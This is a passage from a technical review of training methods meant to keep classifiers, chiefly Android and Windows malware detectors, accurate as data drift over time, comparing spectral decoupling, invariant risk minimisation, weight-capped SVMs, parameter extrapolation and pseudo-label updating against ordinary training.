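The published text contradicts itself about which method was better. Its list of values shows higher ones for weight decay, but the sentence before the list, the caption and the discussion all say that spectral decoupling did significantly better. Most likely, the list swaps the two names by mistake. If the list is right, spectral decoupling made the classifier worse by more than three points.

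On either reading, training on more than ten times as many images made both methods worse by nearly the same amount. Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that the penalty did not prevent the networks from learning the shortcut. They attribute its advantage to greater robustness to changes in the images, and recommend removing obvious misleading correlations from the training data. The added X-rays also lowered the share of patients with COVID-19 to about 4%, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

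The narrow confidence intervals, about 0.01 on either side, may also make the gap between the methods look more certain than it is. Pohjonen and colleagues averaged the predictions of five networks before computing AUROC, so the intervals account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs.

Malware researchers often face the same problem because they tend to get malware from one source and harmless files from another. A detector can then learn to recognise the source, and this experiment gives no reason to expect a logit penalty to prevent this.

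### Did the penalty or the missing weight decay help?

The networks with the logit penalty had no weight decay, so each comparison changed two things. Pohjonen and colleagues describe a search over six values of λ but none over the strength of weight decay, which stayed at 0.0001. The gain could come from adding the logit penalty, from removing weight decay or from comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. Two more groups of networks, one with both penalties and one with neither, would have separated the first two explanations. Puli and colleagues' results on hair colour show how much a better-tuned baseline can shrink the gain.

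The prostate results also depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5. If Dutch staining shifted all the logits in one direction, the baseline might have ranked the tiles well but put too many on the wrong side of the threshold. Choosing a new threshold using a few labelled Dutch slides could then have recovered much of the lost performance.

The group's later study partly answers this objection because it used AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Pohjonen and colleagues trained a larger network on the 2014–2015 slides and tested it on images with altered stain intensities. Across many stain settings, replacing the logit penalty with weight decay lowered AUROC by up to 25 points with ordinary augmentation and by up to 4 points with StrongAugment, their own method, which applies two to five much stronger alterations to each image.

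It is doubtful that the logit penalty caused them. In this study λ was only 0.0001, and the networks also used label smoothing, which in its usual form trains towards a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. The best logit for a cancerous tile is then already finite:

ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94.

Adding the penalty lowers it by less than 0.01. Even at a logit of 50, the penalty contributes a gradient of 0.005, compared with 0.05 from label smoothing. The absence of weight decay may therefore explain more of the difference. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since in the study's other tests, which all used the logit penalty, the best and worst of five networks differed by up to 13 points of AUROC with ordinary augmentation and by up to 3 with StrongAugment.

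The same study includes a test over a longer period, on tissue seven to eight years newer than the training data. Pohjonen and colleagues took tissue from three patients who had surgery in June 2022, had four Finnish laboratories stain it on three types of glass, and scanned every slide with two scanners, which gave 72 images. All the networks in this test used the logit penalty, so the test cannot show what the penalty contributed. It does show that the penalty was not enough, because on 24 of the 72 images, networks trained with RandAugment, a common form of augmentation, scored at least 3 points of AUROC lower than networks trained with StrongAugment.

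## Thirteen training methods tested on data that change over time

Yao and colleagues compared thirteen training methods on six tasks with data covering 7 to 84 years. No method was consistently more accurate on later data than ordinary training (ERM). The thirteen did not include spectral decoupling or separate class penalties, and all the models trained with cross-entropy, so the result applies to those two losses only by analogy. But the analogy is fairly close, because several of the methods had, like spectral decoupling, done well on data with planted shortcuts.

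### Six tasks and two kinds of test

| Task | Input | Prediction | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | US high-school portrait | Gender, two labels | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
| Satellite images | Image of a site | One of 62 land uses | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
| Readmission | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| Mortality | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
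| Headlines | HuffPost headline | One of 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
| Paper titles | Title of a preprint on arXiv | One of 172 research fields | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

(For the satellite images, the main text of the paper gives 2015 as the last training year, but the published image counts only fit 2012.)

In the main test, Yao and colleagues train each model once on all data up to the split date. In the second, they update the model at each time step and test it on the next 3 to 10 years. The two tests led to mostly the same conclusions.

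To make the drift visible, Yao and colleagues tried a range of split dates and kept the one with the largest gap between ERM's accuracy before and after it. This exaggerates the usual effect of drift. It also puts ERM at a slight disadvantage, because they did not look for the dates on which the other methods did worst, and this makes ERM's good results more convincing. Yao and colleagues left out a drug-discovery data set because performance on it dropped suddenly, so the benchmark covers gradual drift and provides little evidence about abrupt changes, such as a new malware family.

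### No method beat ERM on more than three tasks

Besides ERM, the comparison included four families of methods:

- Continual learning trains on the years in order. Fine-tuning does only that. Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence also restrain changes to weights that mattered for earlier years, and A-GEM checks updates against 1,000 stored examples.
- Invariant learning looks for relations that hold in every period. This family includes invariant risk minimisation (IRM), group DRO and deep CORAL, as in the tests on legal text, plus mixup and LISA, which train on blends of two examples.
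- Self-supervised learning (SimCLR and SwAV) first trains on images without labels, so it ran only on the two image tasks.
- Stochastic weight averaging, an ensemble method, averages the network's weights from several points in training.

The scores below are accuracy in per cent, except for mortality, where they are AUC. The last column shows ERM's score on the later years when its training data also included those years.

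| Task | ERM, training period | ERM, later years | Best alternative, later years | ERM trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 (weight averaging) | 94.6 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 (weight averaging) | 57.8 |
| Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 (elastic weight consolidation) | 57.2 |
| Mortality | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 (deep CORAL) | 91.0 |
| Headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 (mixup) | 78.1 |
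| Paper titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 (elastic weight consolidation) | 52.1 |

ERM lost between 4 and 18 points, or 11.5 on average. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which these figures don't support even as a relative decline. Newer training data would have recovered most of the loss on five tasks, although the results in the last column are somewhat too favorable because the test sets appear to include examples the model trained on. On readmission, adding the later years made the model slightly worse, so outdated training data may not explain the decline there.

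The column of best alternatives also overstates the new methods' advantage, since it picks the winner for each task after the results are known. Elastic weight consolidation gained 4.5 points on paper titles but lost 10 on satellite images and 11 on mortality. No method beat ERM's average score on more than three of the six tasks, and none beat it on satellite images. Some of the apparent gains could also be due to chance, since each score averages three runs and ERM's standard deviation was 6 points on Yearbook and 9 on mortality.

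The clearest gain was on paper titles, where all four continual-learning methods beat ERM by more than 4 points. Fine-tuning kept most or all of that lead when Yao and colleagues switched to two other language models. They attribute the lead to training on the most recent years last, which pulls the model towards those years. On satellite images, using a better network helped more than any training method. ERM's accuracy was 48.0% with a small network and 54.1% with a larger one.

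Good results on data sets with planted shortcuts are weak evidence that a loss resists drift. Yao and colleagues point out that invariant learning improves results on two such data sets, Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, but not on natural shifts. The best results for spectral decoupling also come from data sets with planted shortcuts.

### Tuning on the training years

Yao and colleagues tuned each method by cross-validation, holding out a random tenth of each training period (a fifth for the hospital tasks). A developer could have done the same at the split date. But validating on random examples from the old years can hide the benefit of a robust method, as it would have on Colored MNIST. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports gains on tabular data from changing how the training and validation sets are chosen by date, to shorten the gap before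 the test period and reduce validation bias.

The search seems to have been limited for the special methods. The IRM penalty strength was 1.0 on all six tasks, and several other methods ran with default values.

Training was also short. On paper titles, it ran for 6,000 steps of 64 titles each, which is 384,000 examples, or 38% of one pass through the training set. Logits have little time to grow in so few steps, so this benchmark would probably be a poor test of spectral decoupling without longer training.

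### Why invariant risk minimisation did better on laws

IRM raised macro-F1 by up to 23 points on the dated legal and biomedical texts. Here, it and the two other methods that need groups mostly did worse than ERM. The table gives the difference from ERM on later years, in points:

| Task | IRM | Group DRO | Deep CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | +1.0 | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| Satellite images | −9.1 | −10.2 | −4.6 |
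| Readmission | −4.8 | −5.2 | −4.0 |
| Mortality | +3.3 | +4.0 | +5.1 |
| Headlines | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Paper titles | −10.2 | −6.9 | −3.6 |

The most likely reason is the choice of groups. Chalkidis and Søgaard used the labels as groups, while Yao and colleagues used overlapping windows of time, such as 2012–2013, 2013–2014 and 2014–2015 for the headlines. Neighbouring windows share much of their data, which leaves fewer differences for the method to learn from. Separate windows raised IRM's accuracy by 4.7 points on satellite images and 3.1 on paper titles, but lowered its score on the other four tasks. When Santosh and colleagues grouped the laws by period instead of by label, IRM also fell below ordinary training on three of four label sets.

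Rare labels and the choice of metric probably matter too. Most of the gains on legal text came from rare labels, which count as much as common ones in macro-F1 but barely affect accuracy. Suppose 50 of the 172 research fields together make up 2% of the papers, and a method raises the F1 score on each of them from 0 to 0.5. Macro-F1 rises by 14.5 points, but accuracy rises by about one point. Yearbook has two labels of similar size, so a method can't make gains on rare labels there.

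A slow decline in accuracy is not enough to recommend a method, because the method may have fitted the old data badly, as IRM did. In the training period, IRM was already 7 points less accurate than ERM on paper titles and 11 points less accurate on satellite images. On the satellite images, it then lost only 1.6 points, compared with 4.0 for ERM, but it was still far less accurate.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, found a similar pattern among network architectures tested on portraits, product reviews and research abstracts from different years. The models with the highest accuracy in the training period declined fastest, while frozen pretrained networks declined more gradually from a lower starting point. For the abstracts, they trained every model with the loss on positive examples multiplied by the ratio of negatives to positives, so the study can't show whether this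 weighting slowed the decline.

### Spectral decoupling on new machines, people and devices

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) directly compared spectral decoupling with ERM across several natural shifts, but the shifts are not between years. It tested nine methods on brain recordings, videos and motion sensor data. It tried 20 random settings for each method and chose among them using held-out data from the training groups.

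| Task and what is new in the test data | ERM | Spectral decoupling | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages, new machine | 62.8% | 60.8% | 58.7% |
| Sleep stages, new age group | 67.3% | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| Imagined movements, new research group | 64.3% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Sign language, new signer | 53.4% | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Physical activity, new device | 84.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Average | 66.4% | 66.2% | 62.6% |

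Spectral decoupling made no difference on average, with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

Spectral decoupling also failed on two sets of short videos of coloured digits, in which colour is a misleading cue, as in Colored MNIST. Every method scored about 10% with settings chosen on the training groups. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues chose the settings on the test data, IRM scored 53% and 51%, but spectral decoupling scored only 27% and 32%, about the same as ERM. It had scored 68% in the 2021 experiment on single coloured digits. The tasks differ, but the earlier result may be fragile.

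### Android malware as graphs of function calls

Tran and colleagues built a benchmark for detectors that read an Android app as a graph, with functions as nodes and calls between them as links. They wanted to split the data by date but had too few samples. They therefore trained on five classes, including adware, downloaders and harmless apps, and tested on different strains from the same broad categories. A second test set contains categories absent from training.

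With the standard features, which describe only the shape of the graph, the accuracy of all four network types fell from 86–94% to about 48% on the new strains. Tran and colleagues tried three methods that adjust a trained model using unlabelled examples of the new strains, which changed accuracy by between −3 and +2 points. They did not try any robust losses.

Describing what each function in the code does helped far more. Tran and colleagues added function names, instruction statistics and a language model's numerical summary of the code, and the best version for each network reached 57% to 62%. The two simpler networks gained the most and overtook the two more powerful ones on the new strains, although they had been less accurate on the original data. These experiments did not measure change over time, but they showed that the features limited performance, and a loss can only reweight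 the features a detector already has.

### Losses that use the dates

A loss can also take account of when each example appeared. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, multiply the average loss of each past period by a weight. If k = 1 is the most recent of K periods, the weight is

β_k = α₁/K + α₂ · [1 if k = 1, otherwise 0] + α₃ · θ^(k−1)/(1 + θ + … + θ^(K−1)),

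where the three α's sum to 1. The first term treats all periods equally, the second favours the latest one, and the third fades with age at a rate set by θ. Cross-validation chooses the mixture.

They took networks that Yao and colleagues had trained on Yearbook and refitted the last layer with these weights. Accuracy on photos taken after 1970 rose for ten of eleven methods, including ERM, where it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. They published no comparison with a last layer refitted using equal weights, so some of the gain may come from refitting alone. They tried this only on Yearbook, one of the six tasks.

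Zheng and colleagues applied a version of IRM to Android malware, with the months of 2014 as groups, and tested it on apps from 2015 to June 2025. Training has two stages. The first teaches the network to place similar apps close together, and the second adds the IRM penalty, computed separately for each month. The table shows the average monthly F1 score in selected test years:

| Training | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
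|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.859 | 0.752 | 0.713 | 0.689 | 0.638 |
| First stage only | 0.902 | 0.783 | 0.747 | 0.704 | 0.637 |
| First stage, then invariance penalty | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.765 | 0.731 | 0.662 |

The benefit of the first stage shrank from 4 points to nothing. The benefit of the invariance penalty grew from nothing in 2015 to 2.5 points by 2023, as expected of a defence against long-term drift. The benefit of the logit penalty in the Windows malware test showed no such growth.

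Zheng and colleagues argue that IRM works poorly when training starts from random weights and needs a network that has already learned rich features. That would fit the results of Yao and colleagues, whose IRM models were often less accurate than ERM models even on data from the years they were trained on. The penalty still recovered only a small part of what the detector lost over the eight years.

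## An Android malware classifier that limits features that decay

The dates of the training files can also show that an individual feature became rarer in malware month after month. In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) used these dates to find features that were becoming less useful, and limited the weights a classifier could give those features. Their classifier, SVM with Custom Bounds (SVM-CB), caught less malware than an ordinary classifier at first, but its performance declined much more slowly over the next two years.

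### Weight times trend

The baseline is Drebin, an Android detector that checks each app for hundreds of thousands of features, such as permissions, function calls and web addresses. Drebin uses a support vector machine (SVM). Its score f works like the toy detector's logit, with a threshold of zero, but the loss is different. With y = +1 for malware and y = −1 for harmless apps, the hinge loss is

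max(0, 1 − yf).

It is zero once the score is on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it, so it does not keep pushing scores further from zero as cross-entropy does.

The average malware score in a given month is the sum of each feature's weight times the share of malware that has the feature, plus the constant. If that share changes by m per month, a feature with weight w changes the average score by w × m per month. Angioni and colleagues call this product T-stability. They estimate m by fitting a straight line to the feature's monthly share among the training malware. These are some of the features with clearly negative values:

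| Feature of the app | Weight | Monthly change in share of malware | T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts when the user unlocks the phone | 0.803 | −2.6 points | −0.021 |
| Reacts when another app is installed | 0.703 | −3.2 points | −0.022 |
| Uses an old encryption method, DES | 0.489 | −1.8 points | −0.009 |
| Contains the address of Google's home page | −0.437 | +4.9 points | −0.021 |

The first three features indicate malware but were disappearing from it. The fourth indicates harmless software but was spreading in malware, perhaps because malware authors wanted their apps to look harmless. T-stability is zero for a feature whose share is steady, even if its weight is large, and for a fast-changing feature with zero weight in the SVM.

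Training takes two rounds. The first trains an ordinary SVM, uses its weights to calculate each feature's T-stability, and selects the 100 features with the most negative values. The second trains a new classifier by gradient descent on the hinge loss and, after every step, clips the selected features' weights to between −r and r. The other weights have no cap, so they can grow to compensate.

### A fading feature and a stable one

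Suppose the training data contain 100 malicious and 100 harmless apps, and the detector reads only two features:

| Features present | Malicious apps | Harmless apps |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 0 |
| Fading feature only | 32 | 5 |
| Stable feature only | 12 | 15 |
| Neither | 8 | 80 |

The hinge loss is lowest when the fading feature has a weight of 2, the stable feature has a weight of 0 and the constant is −1. The SVM therefore flags exactly the apps with the fading feature, which is 80% of the malware and 5% of the harmless apps.

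Over the training year, however, the fading feature's share of malware dropped by 2 points a month, from 91% in January to 69% in December. Its T-stability is 2 × (−0.02) = −0.04. With a cap of 0.2 on its weight, the best solution gives the stable feature a weight of 1.8, and the detector flags exactly the apps with the stable feature. If the trend continues, the two detectors compare as follows:

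| Months after training | Malware caught without cap | Malware caught with cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 60% |
| 6 | 57% | 60% |
| 12 | 45% | 60% |
| 24 | 21% | 60% |

The capped detector is worse for the first four months and better afterwards, but it flags 15% of the harmless apps instead of 5%.

The cap helps here because the SVM had ignored the stable feature. If 12 of the harmless apps with only the stable feature had instead had neither feature, the SVM would have flagged apps with either one. Capping the fading feature could then have reduced detection but not improved it.

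### Two years of later apps

Angioni and colleagues used 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious apps collected for the original TESSERACT study. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on each month of 2015 and 2016, but did not discuss the last two months because those contained too few apps. They calculated T-stability from the 2014 apps alone, so a developer could have calculated it at the time. They tried a loose cap of 0.8 and a tight one of 0.2.

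The uncapped SVM detected 76.4% of the malware in the first month but only 28.8% in month 16, before recovering to 45.3% in month 21. With the tight cap, detection started below 70%, stayed mostly between 50% and 60%, and ended at 35.8% in month 22. With the loose cap, detection fell from 69.4% to 43.2% over the same period.

Angioni and colleagues published monthly counts of malicious apps, which indicate how reliable these figures are. The first month had 144 malicious apps, so the loose cap's initial loss of 7 points amounts to ten apps. Month 16 had 612, and the tight cap's advantage was probably well over 100 apps. Month 22 had 81, and the two caps differed by six apps.

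The study also compared how well the classifiers separate malware from harmless apps at false positive rates (FPRs) of up to 5%. By this measure, the uncapped SVM was best at first but fell behind both capped versions around month 10. This is stronger evidence for capping than the Windows malware test provided for its combined loss, because a detector cannot do better on this measure just by flagging more apps.

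The caps may not have caused the whole improvement. Of the 20 unstable features whose weights the paper lists, only two had a weight above 0.8 in the ordinary SVM, so the loose cap should have changed little unless many of the other 80 had larger weights. The capped classifiers were also trained differently. They started from zero and took 2,000 gradient steps, which may have limited their weights much as early stopping does. A classifier trained in the same way without caps would have shown how much the caps contributed.

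The average score for harmless apps hardly changed over the two years, while the average for malware fell below zero after about ten months. When mostly the malware scores change, a lower threshold or a higher penalty on missed malware can offset some of the decline.

Zheng and colleagues later tested the capped SVM over a longer period, again training on apps from 2014. The table gives average monthly F1 scores, with their own neural network in the last column:

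| Test year | Drebin | Drebin with caps | Network with full invariance training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | 0.928 |
| 2017 | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.815 |
| 2019 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.769 |
| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.717 |
| 2023 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.665 |

The caps again lowered accuracy at first and raised it later, but the improvement did not appear until 2019, whereas before it had taken ten months. A company that retrains its detector every year would have seen only the lower accuracy. By 2021, however, the capped SVM had caught up with a far more complicated neural network.

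*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports that SVM-CB, trained on apps from 2017 to 2019, qualified for a 2025 competition that required an FPR of at most 1% on harmless apps from 2020 to 2022. This shows that a capped detector can work at a practical FPR, but it is not an advantage of the caps, because plain Drebin qualified too.

### Temporal invariance in neural networks

T-stability needs one weight per feature, which a neural network does not have. Zheng and colleagues instead use their version of invariant risk minimisation, which penalises the network if multiplying its logits by a common factor would lower the loss in any one month.

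Suppose that 90% of the apps with a certain feature were malicious in January and 70% in December, with equally many apps in both months. Cross-entropy on the pooled data gives these apps a probability p of 0.8, which is a logit z of 1.39. If q is the true share of malware in a month, the loss changes with the common factor at a rate of (p − q)z:

- January: (0.8 − 0.9) × 1.39 = −0.14
- December: (0.8 − 0.7) × 1.39 = +0.14

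The two months' values cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training doesn't change how much the classifier relies on the feature. The penalty squares each month's value before averaging, which gives 0.019, and relying less on the feature lowers this penalty. If 80% of the apps with the feature were malware in both months, the penalty would be zero.

Zheng and colleagues got better results on data from 2015 with monthly groups than with quarterly ones (0.928 and 0.915), but worse results on data from 2021 (0.717 and 0.750). They suggest that quarters differ more from one another and so reveal larger changes. A developer in 2014 could not have known which grouping would work better in the long run.

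Simpler methods give part of the improvement. Without any safeguard against overfitting, the ordinary network scored 0.651 in 2021. Dropout alone raised the score to 0.686, an increase about half as large as the one from full invariance training with monthly groups.

T-stability and the invariance penalty can treat the same feature differently. In a case study of adware, Zheng and colleagues found that their network relied heavily on whether an app reacts to the user unlocking the phone or to a new installation. They regard both as lasting signs of adware, which uses such events to time its advertisements. Yet Angioni and colleagues found both features among the most unstable in malware from the same year.

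Both could be right, because they measure different things. T-stability tracks how much of the malware has a feature, while the invariance penalty tracks how reliably the feature indicates malware when it is present. If this kind of adware becomes less common, the first figure falls but the second need not. Capping the feature's weight then makes the detector worse at catching the adware that remains. (The case study is weak evidence for invariance training itself, since the ordinary network also ranked both features near the top for the newer of the two adware families.)

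### Extrapolating the model's parameters

A more ambitious approach is to predict the model's parameters for the next period. In *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this called FreKoo. It treats the parameters at successive times as a time series and extends the series by one period.

1. A Fourier transform splits each parameter's history into oscillations of different frequencies. FreKoo keeps the strongest, which are usually slow trends and cycles, and treats the rest as noise.
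2. An encoder network converts the slow part into a list of numbers, and a learned matrix K advances this list by one period. This is the "Koopman operator" in the method's name.
3. FreKoo does not extrapolate the fast part. It adds a penalty on abrupt changes in it and carries its latest value forward.
4. A decoder network combines the two parts into the parameters for the next period.

"Spectral" here refers to the frequencies in step 1. This method is unrelated to spectral decoupling, where the word refers to the singular values of a matrix.

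Yu and colleagues tested FreKoo on seven data sets, none of them malware, and it came first on six. The classification errors on four of them were:

| Data set | One model for all past periods | Best earlier method | FreKoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents that rotate by 18° per period | 22.4% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Digits that rotate steadily | 18.6% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Electricity prices | 23.0% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
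| Popularity of online news | 33.8% | 33.5% | 32.3% |

Rotating crescents are ideal for extrapolation because each step is the same as the last. Electricity prices follow daily and seasonal cycles, and removing the frequency split raised FreKoo's error on them from 9.2% to 14.2%. On news articles, no method did much better than a single model, perhaps because there was little regular change to extrapolate.

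These tests cover only predictions for the next period. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, notes that FreKoo needs evenly spaced periods and a manually set frequency cut-off. FreKoo++ removes both restrictions and can predict for any future date, but the paper also shows that errors in the estimated trend affect predictions more as the horizon grows. For example, if a parameter actually shrinks by 3% a month and the model estimates 5%, the predicted value is 2% too low after one month and 39% too low after two years.

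Simpler forms of extrapolation have mostly failed on real data. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, took the difference between a model's two latest versions and moved the parameters further in the same direction. They tried this on news text and on four of the tasks that Yao and colleagues assembled, including yearbook portraits and paper titles. Neither extrapolating this way nor averaging past versions consistently beat the latest model.

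They then chose the step size using future data, which developers would not have in practice. For news summaries, the best step was often smaller than the last change and sometimes negative, meaning the parameters should have moved back. Madaan and colleagues did not test FreKoo. They consider such non-linear methods impractical for large models, partly because public data sets often cover only about ten points in time.

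Shrinking all the parameters of the latest model towards zero helped on news text but not on the four classification tasks. One possible reason is that the news measure penalised overconfidence, whereas scaling down a classifier's logits does not change which class scores highest.

### When each assumption fails

Spectral decoupling spreads a model's reliance over more features, regardless of which will last. This fails if the additional features are noise or decay along with the main one, as in the test with seven misleading cues at once. It is also unnecessary if the main feature stays reliable.

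The methods in this section assume that past change predicts future change, which can be wrong. A feature may stay steady throughout the training period and then disappear within weeks, for instance because a new version of Android blocks the technique behind it. Its T-stability would be zero, the invariance penalty would not discourage the classifier from relying on it, and FreKoo would have no trend to continue. Spectral decoupling is more likely to help, provided the old data contain other useful features.

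Trends also end, as the share of malware that reacts to new installations shows. It fell by 3.2 percentage points a month in 2014, a rate that could not have lasted more than 31 months even from 100%. A feature can also become useful again when an old malware family returns, and a cap would then limit its weight.

Random variation is less of a concern for the features that Angioni and colleagues list. The listed slopes range from 0.5 to 4.9 points a month, and the standard error of a slope, given the monthly numbers of malicious apps in 2014, is at most about 0.3 points a month if the apps are independent. The declines in 2014 were therefore probably real, but one year of data is not enough to tell whether they were lasting or due to a temporary surge in one malware family.

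A developer can partly check the assumption before deployment by calculating T-stability on the first eight months of training data and testing whether the same features kept losing value in the last four. If they did not, there is little reason to cap them.

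## Updating the detector with newer samples

All the defences so far use only data from before the cut-off date. But a company that runs a detector keeps receiving files and can retrain on them, so a new loss should do as well as retraining, or at least improve the detector between updates. The most relevant comparison is ADAPT, an updating method from Alam and colleagues, because it and a heavier penalty on misses are both based on the idea that malware drifts more than harmless software.

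### Does malware drift more?

Alam and colleagues argue that malware authors change their programs to escape detection, while the developers of harmless apps have no reason to. As evidence, they show that detectors gave the correct class a lower average probability for later malware than for later harmless apps. This evidence is weak by itself, because only about a tenth of the training apps were malware, and a detector is usually less confident about the rarer class even without drift.

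Their results contain better evidence. For each data set, they compared a detector that they never updated with one that they retrained every month on correctly labelled new files. These are the error rates for XGBoost, a boosted-tree program similar to LightGBM:

| Test files | Missed malware, never updated | Missed malware, retrained | False alarms, never updated | False alarms, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
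| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 65.6% | 41.2% | 0.66% | 0.52% |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 0.97% | 0.67% |
| Windows files, 2018 (EMBER) | 11.4% | 10.1% | 3.58% | 3.46% |
| Windows files, 2020 (BODMAS) | 1.23% | 0.61% | 0.30% | 0.21% |

Without updates, the FNR rose by far more points than the FPR on all four sets. The two Windows sets have roughly as much malware as harmless software, so an imbalance in the training data can't fully explain the difference.

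However, percentage points exaggerate the difference. Few harmless files score anywhere near the threshold, so they could drift as far as malware without causing many false alarms. A rough correction assumes, as before, that each class's scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread. On the apps from 2013–2018, the error rates imply that malware moved 0.75 standard deviations towards the harmless side, while harmless apps moved 0.14 the other way. On the apps from 2020–2021, the figures are 0.62 and 0.08. On BODMAS, malware moved only about twice as far as harmless files. Malware seems to drift more, although some of the difference could come from the retrained detector having seen more examples.

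Alam and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, but it assumes the point at issue, that malware moves further than harmless files. The argument limits the error on each class to 1/(1 − ρR) times the earlier loss, where ρ is how far the class moves and R limits the size of the model's weights. If ρR is 0.5 for malware and 0.1 for harmless files, the multiples are 2 and about 1.1. A higher limit on the error also doesn't guarantee a higher error.

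### Training on the detector's own predictions

ADAPT updates a detector every month without using human labels for that month's files. It trains on pseudo-labels, which are the detector's own confident predictions treated as correct. If one of those predictions is wrong, retraining on it can make the detector more confident in the mistake.

Each class has its own confidence threshold. The method adjusts both every month:

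monthly threshold = w · (average confidence in this month's predictions of that class) + (1 − w) · (base threshold),

where w is between 0 and 0.5. For XGBoost on the apps from 2013–2018, the best base thresholds were 0.70 for malware and 0.97 for harmless apps. Leaving aside the monthly adjustment, a file becomes a malware example if its predicted probability of malware is above 0.70, and a harmless example if that probability is below 0.03. Everything in between stays out of training.

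The low threshold for malware lets in new variants to which the detector gives only moderate confidence scores. The high threshold for harmless files keeps out malware that resembles them, which would otherwise be labelled harmless and train the detector to miss more malware.

ADAPT then adds altered copies of the training files, with some feature values taken from other files of the same class. It discards any copy that the detector mislabels. It also adds mixup examples (blends of two files), which make the detector less overconfident. Finally, it retrains the detector on all of these and the original labelled files.

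| Test files | F1, never updated | F1, ADAPT | F1, retrained on true labels | Missed malware, ADAPT | False alarms, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 | 56.6% | 0.24% |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 | 22.2% | 2.26% |
| Windows files, 2018 (EMBER) | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 8.70% | 4.45% |
| Windows files, 2020 (BODMAS) | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.61% | 0.24% |

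With XGBoost, ADAPT improved F1 on every set and recovered about half of the lost F1 on the newer Android apps and a third on the older ones. The benefit does not last indefinitely. On the older apps, XGBoost with ADAPT had an F1 score of 83.7 in the first test year but averaged 73.2 over all five and a half years. More harmless apps received malware pseudo-labels over time, especially after four years, which explains why the FPR more than doubled.

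ADAPT also relies on some labels, because Alam and colleagues chose its settings for the Android sets using six months of labelled apps from after the training year. A company with those labels could also have trained on them.

### What this means for penalising misses

The greater drift of malware is the best argument for the 5-to-1 penalty from the Windows test, but it supports a lower decision threshold equally well. As a rough estimate for the apps from 2013–2018, under the bell-curve assumption, lowering the never-updated detector's threshold until its FPR matched ADAPT's 2.26% would cut missed malware from 43% to about 30%. ADAPT cut it to 22%. Lowering the threshold would therefore have achieved around 60% of ADAPT's reduction in misses at the same false positive rate. On the apps from 2020–2021, ADAPT reduced both kinds of error, which changing a fixed detector's threshold cannot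 do.

ADAPT's separate thresholds trade misses against false alarms, as class penalties do. In a test on the first six months of the older apps, Alam and colleagues used the high threshold for both classes instead. For a neural network, misses rose from 21.4% to 25.1% and false alarms fell from 0.66% to 0.50%. For XGBoost, both rates changed by less than one percentage point.

These results don't support a particular penalty ratio. The retrained detector still missed 41% of the malware in the newer Android set, so much of its imbalance between misses and false alarms is not due to outdated training data. The experiments also don't test heavier penalties. Class balancing was an option in the search over settings, but Alam and colleagues did not compare detectors with and without it.

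### A small number of true labels

True labels helped much more than pseudo-labels. When Alam and colleagues added labels for the 50 apps each month with the least certain XGBoost predictions, F1 reached 81.3 on the newer Android set and 88.7 on the older one. With labels for 50 random apps a month, F1 was 62.5 and 79.2. Adding ADAPT to the 50 chosen labels raised F1 by less than a point on either set.

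Oddly, the detector retrained with 50 chosen labels a month also beat the one retrained on all the true labels, which scored 68.3 and 85.5. A likely reason is that the chosen labels accumulate, whereas the main procedure adds only the current month's files to the original training data. If so, the "true labels" column above understates how well full retraining can perform.

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared eight ways of choosing which files to label. They updated detectors monthly on Windows files from EMBER and quarterly on ELSA, a collection of Android apps, with test apps from January 2020 to June 2022. They measured F1 at an FPR of 1%. These are the results for a random forest, which averages many decision trees:

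| Share of new files labelled | F1, Android (ELSA) | F1, Windows (EMBER) |
|---|---|---|
| None, never updated | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| 1%, best selection method | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| 10%, random selection | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| 10%, best selection method | 84.5 | 90.4 |
| 100% | 86.1 | 91.4 |

Labelling a tenth of the files recovered 80% of the lost performance on Android and 96% on Windows. The Windows figure probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. The data combine the 2017 and 2018 editions of EMBER, whose makers selected files differently, so some of the change that updating corrected was artificial. When only 1% of files could be labelled, picking files as different from one another as possible left both detectors worse than if they had not been updated.

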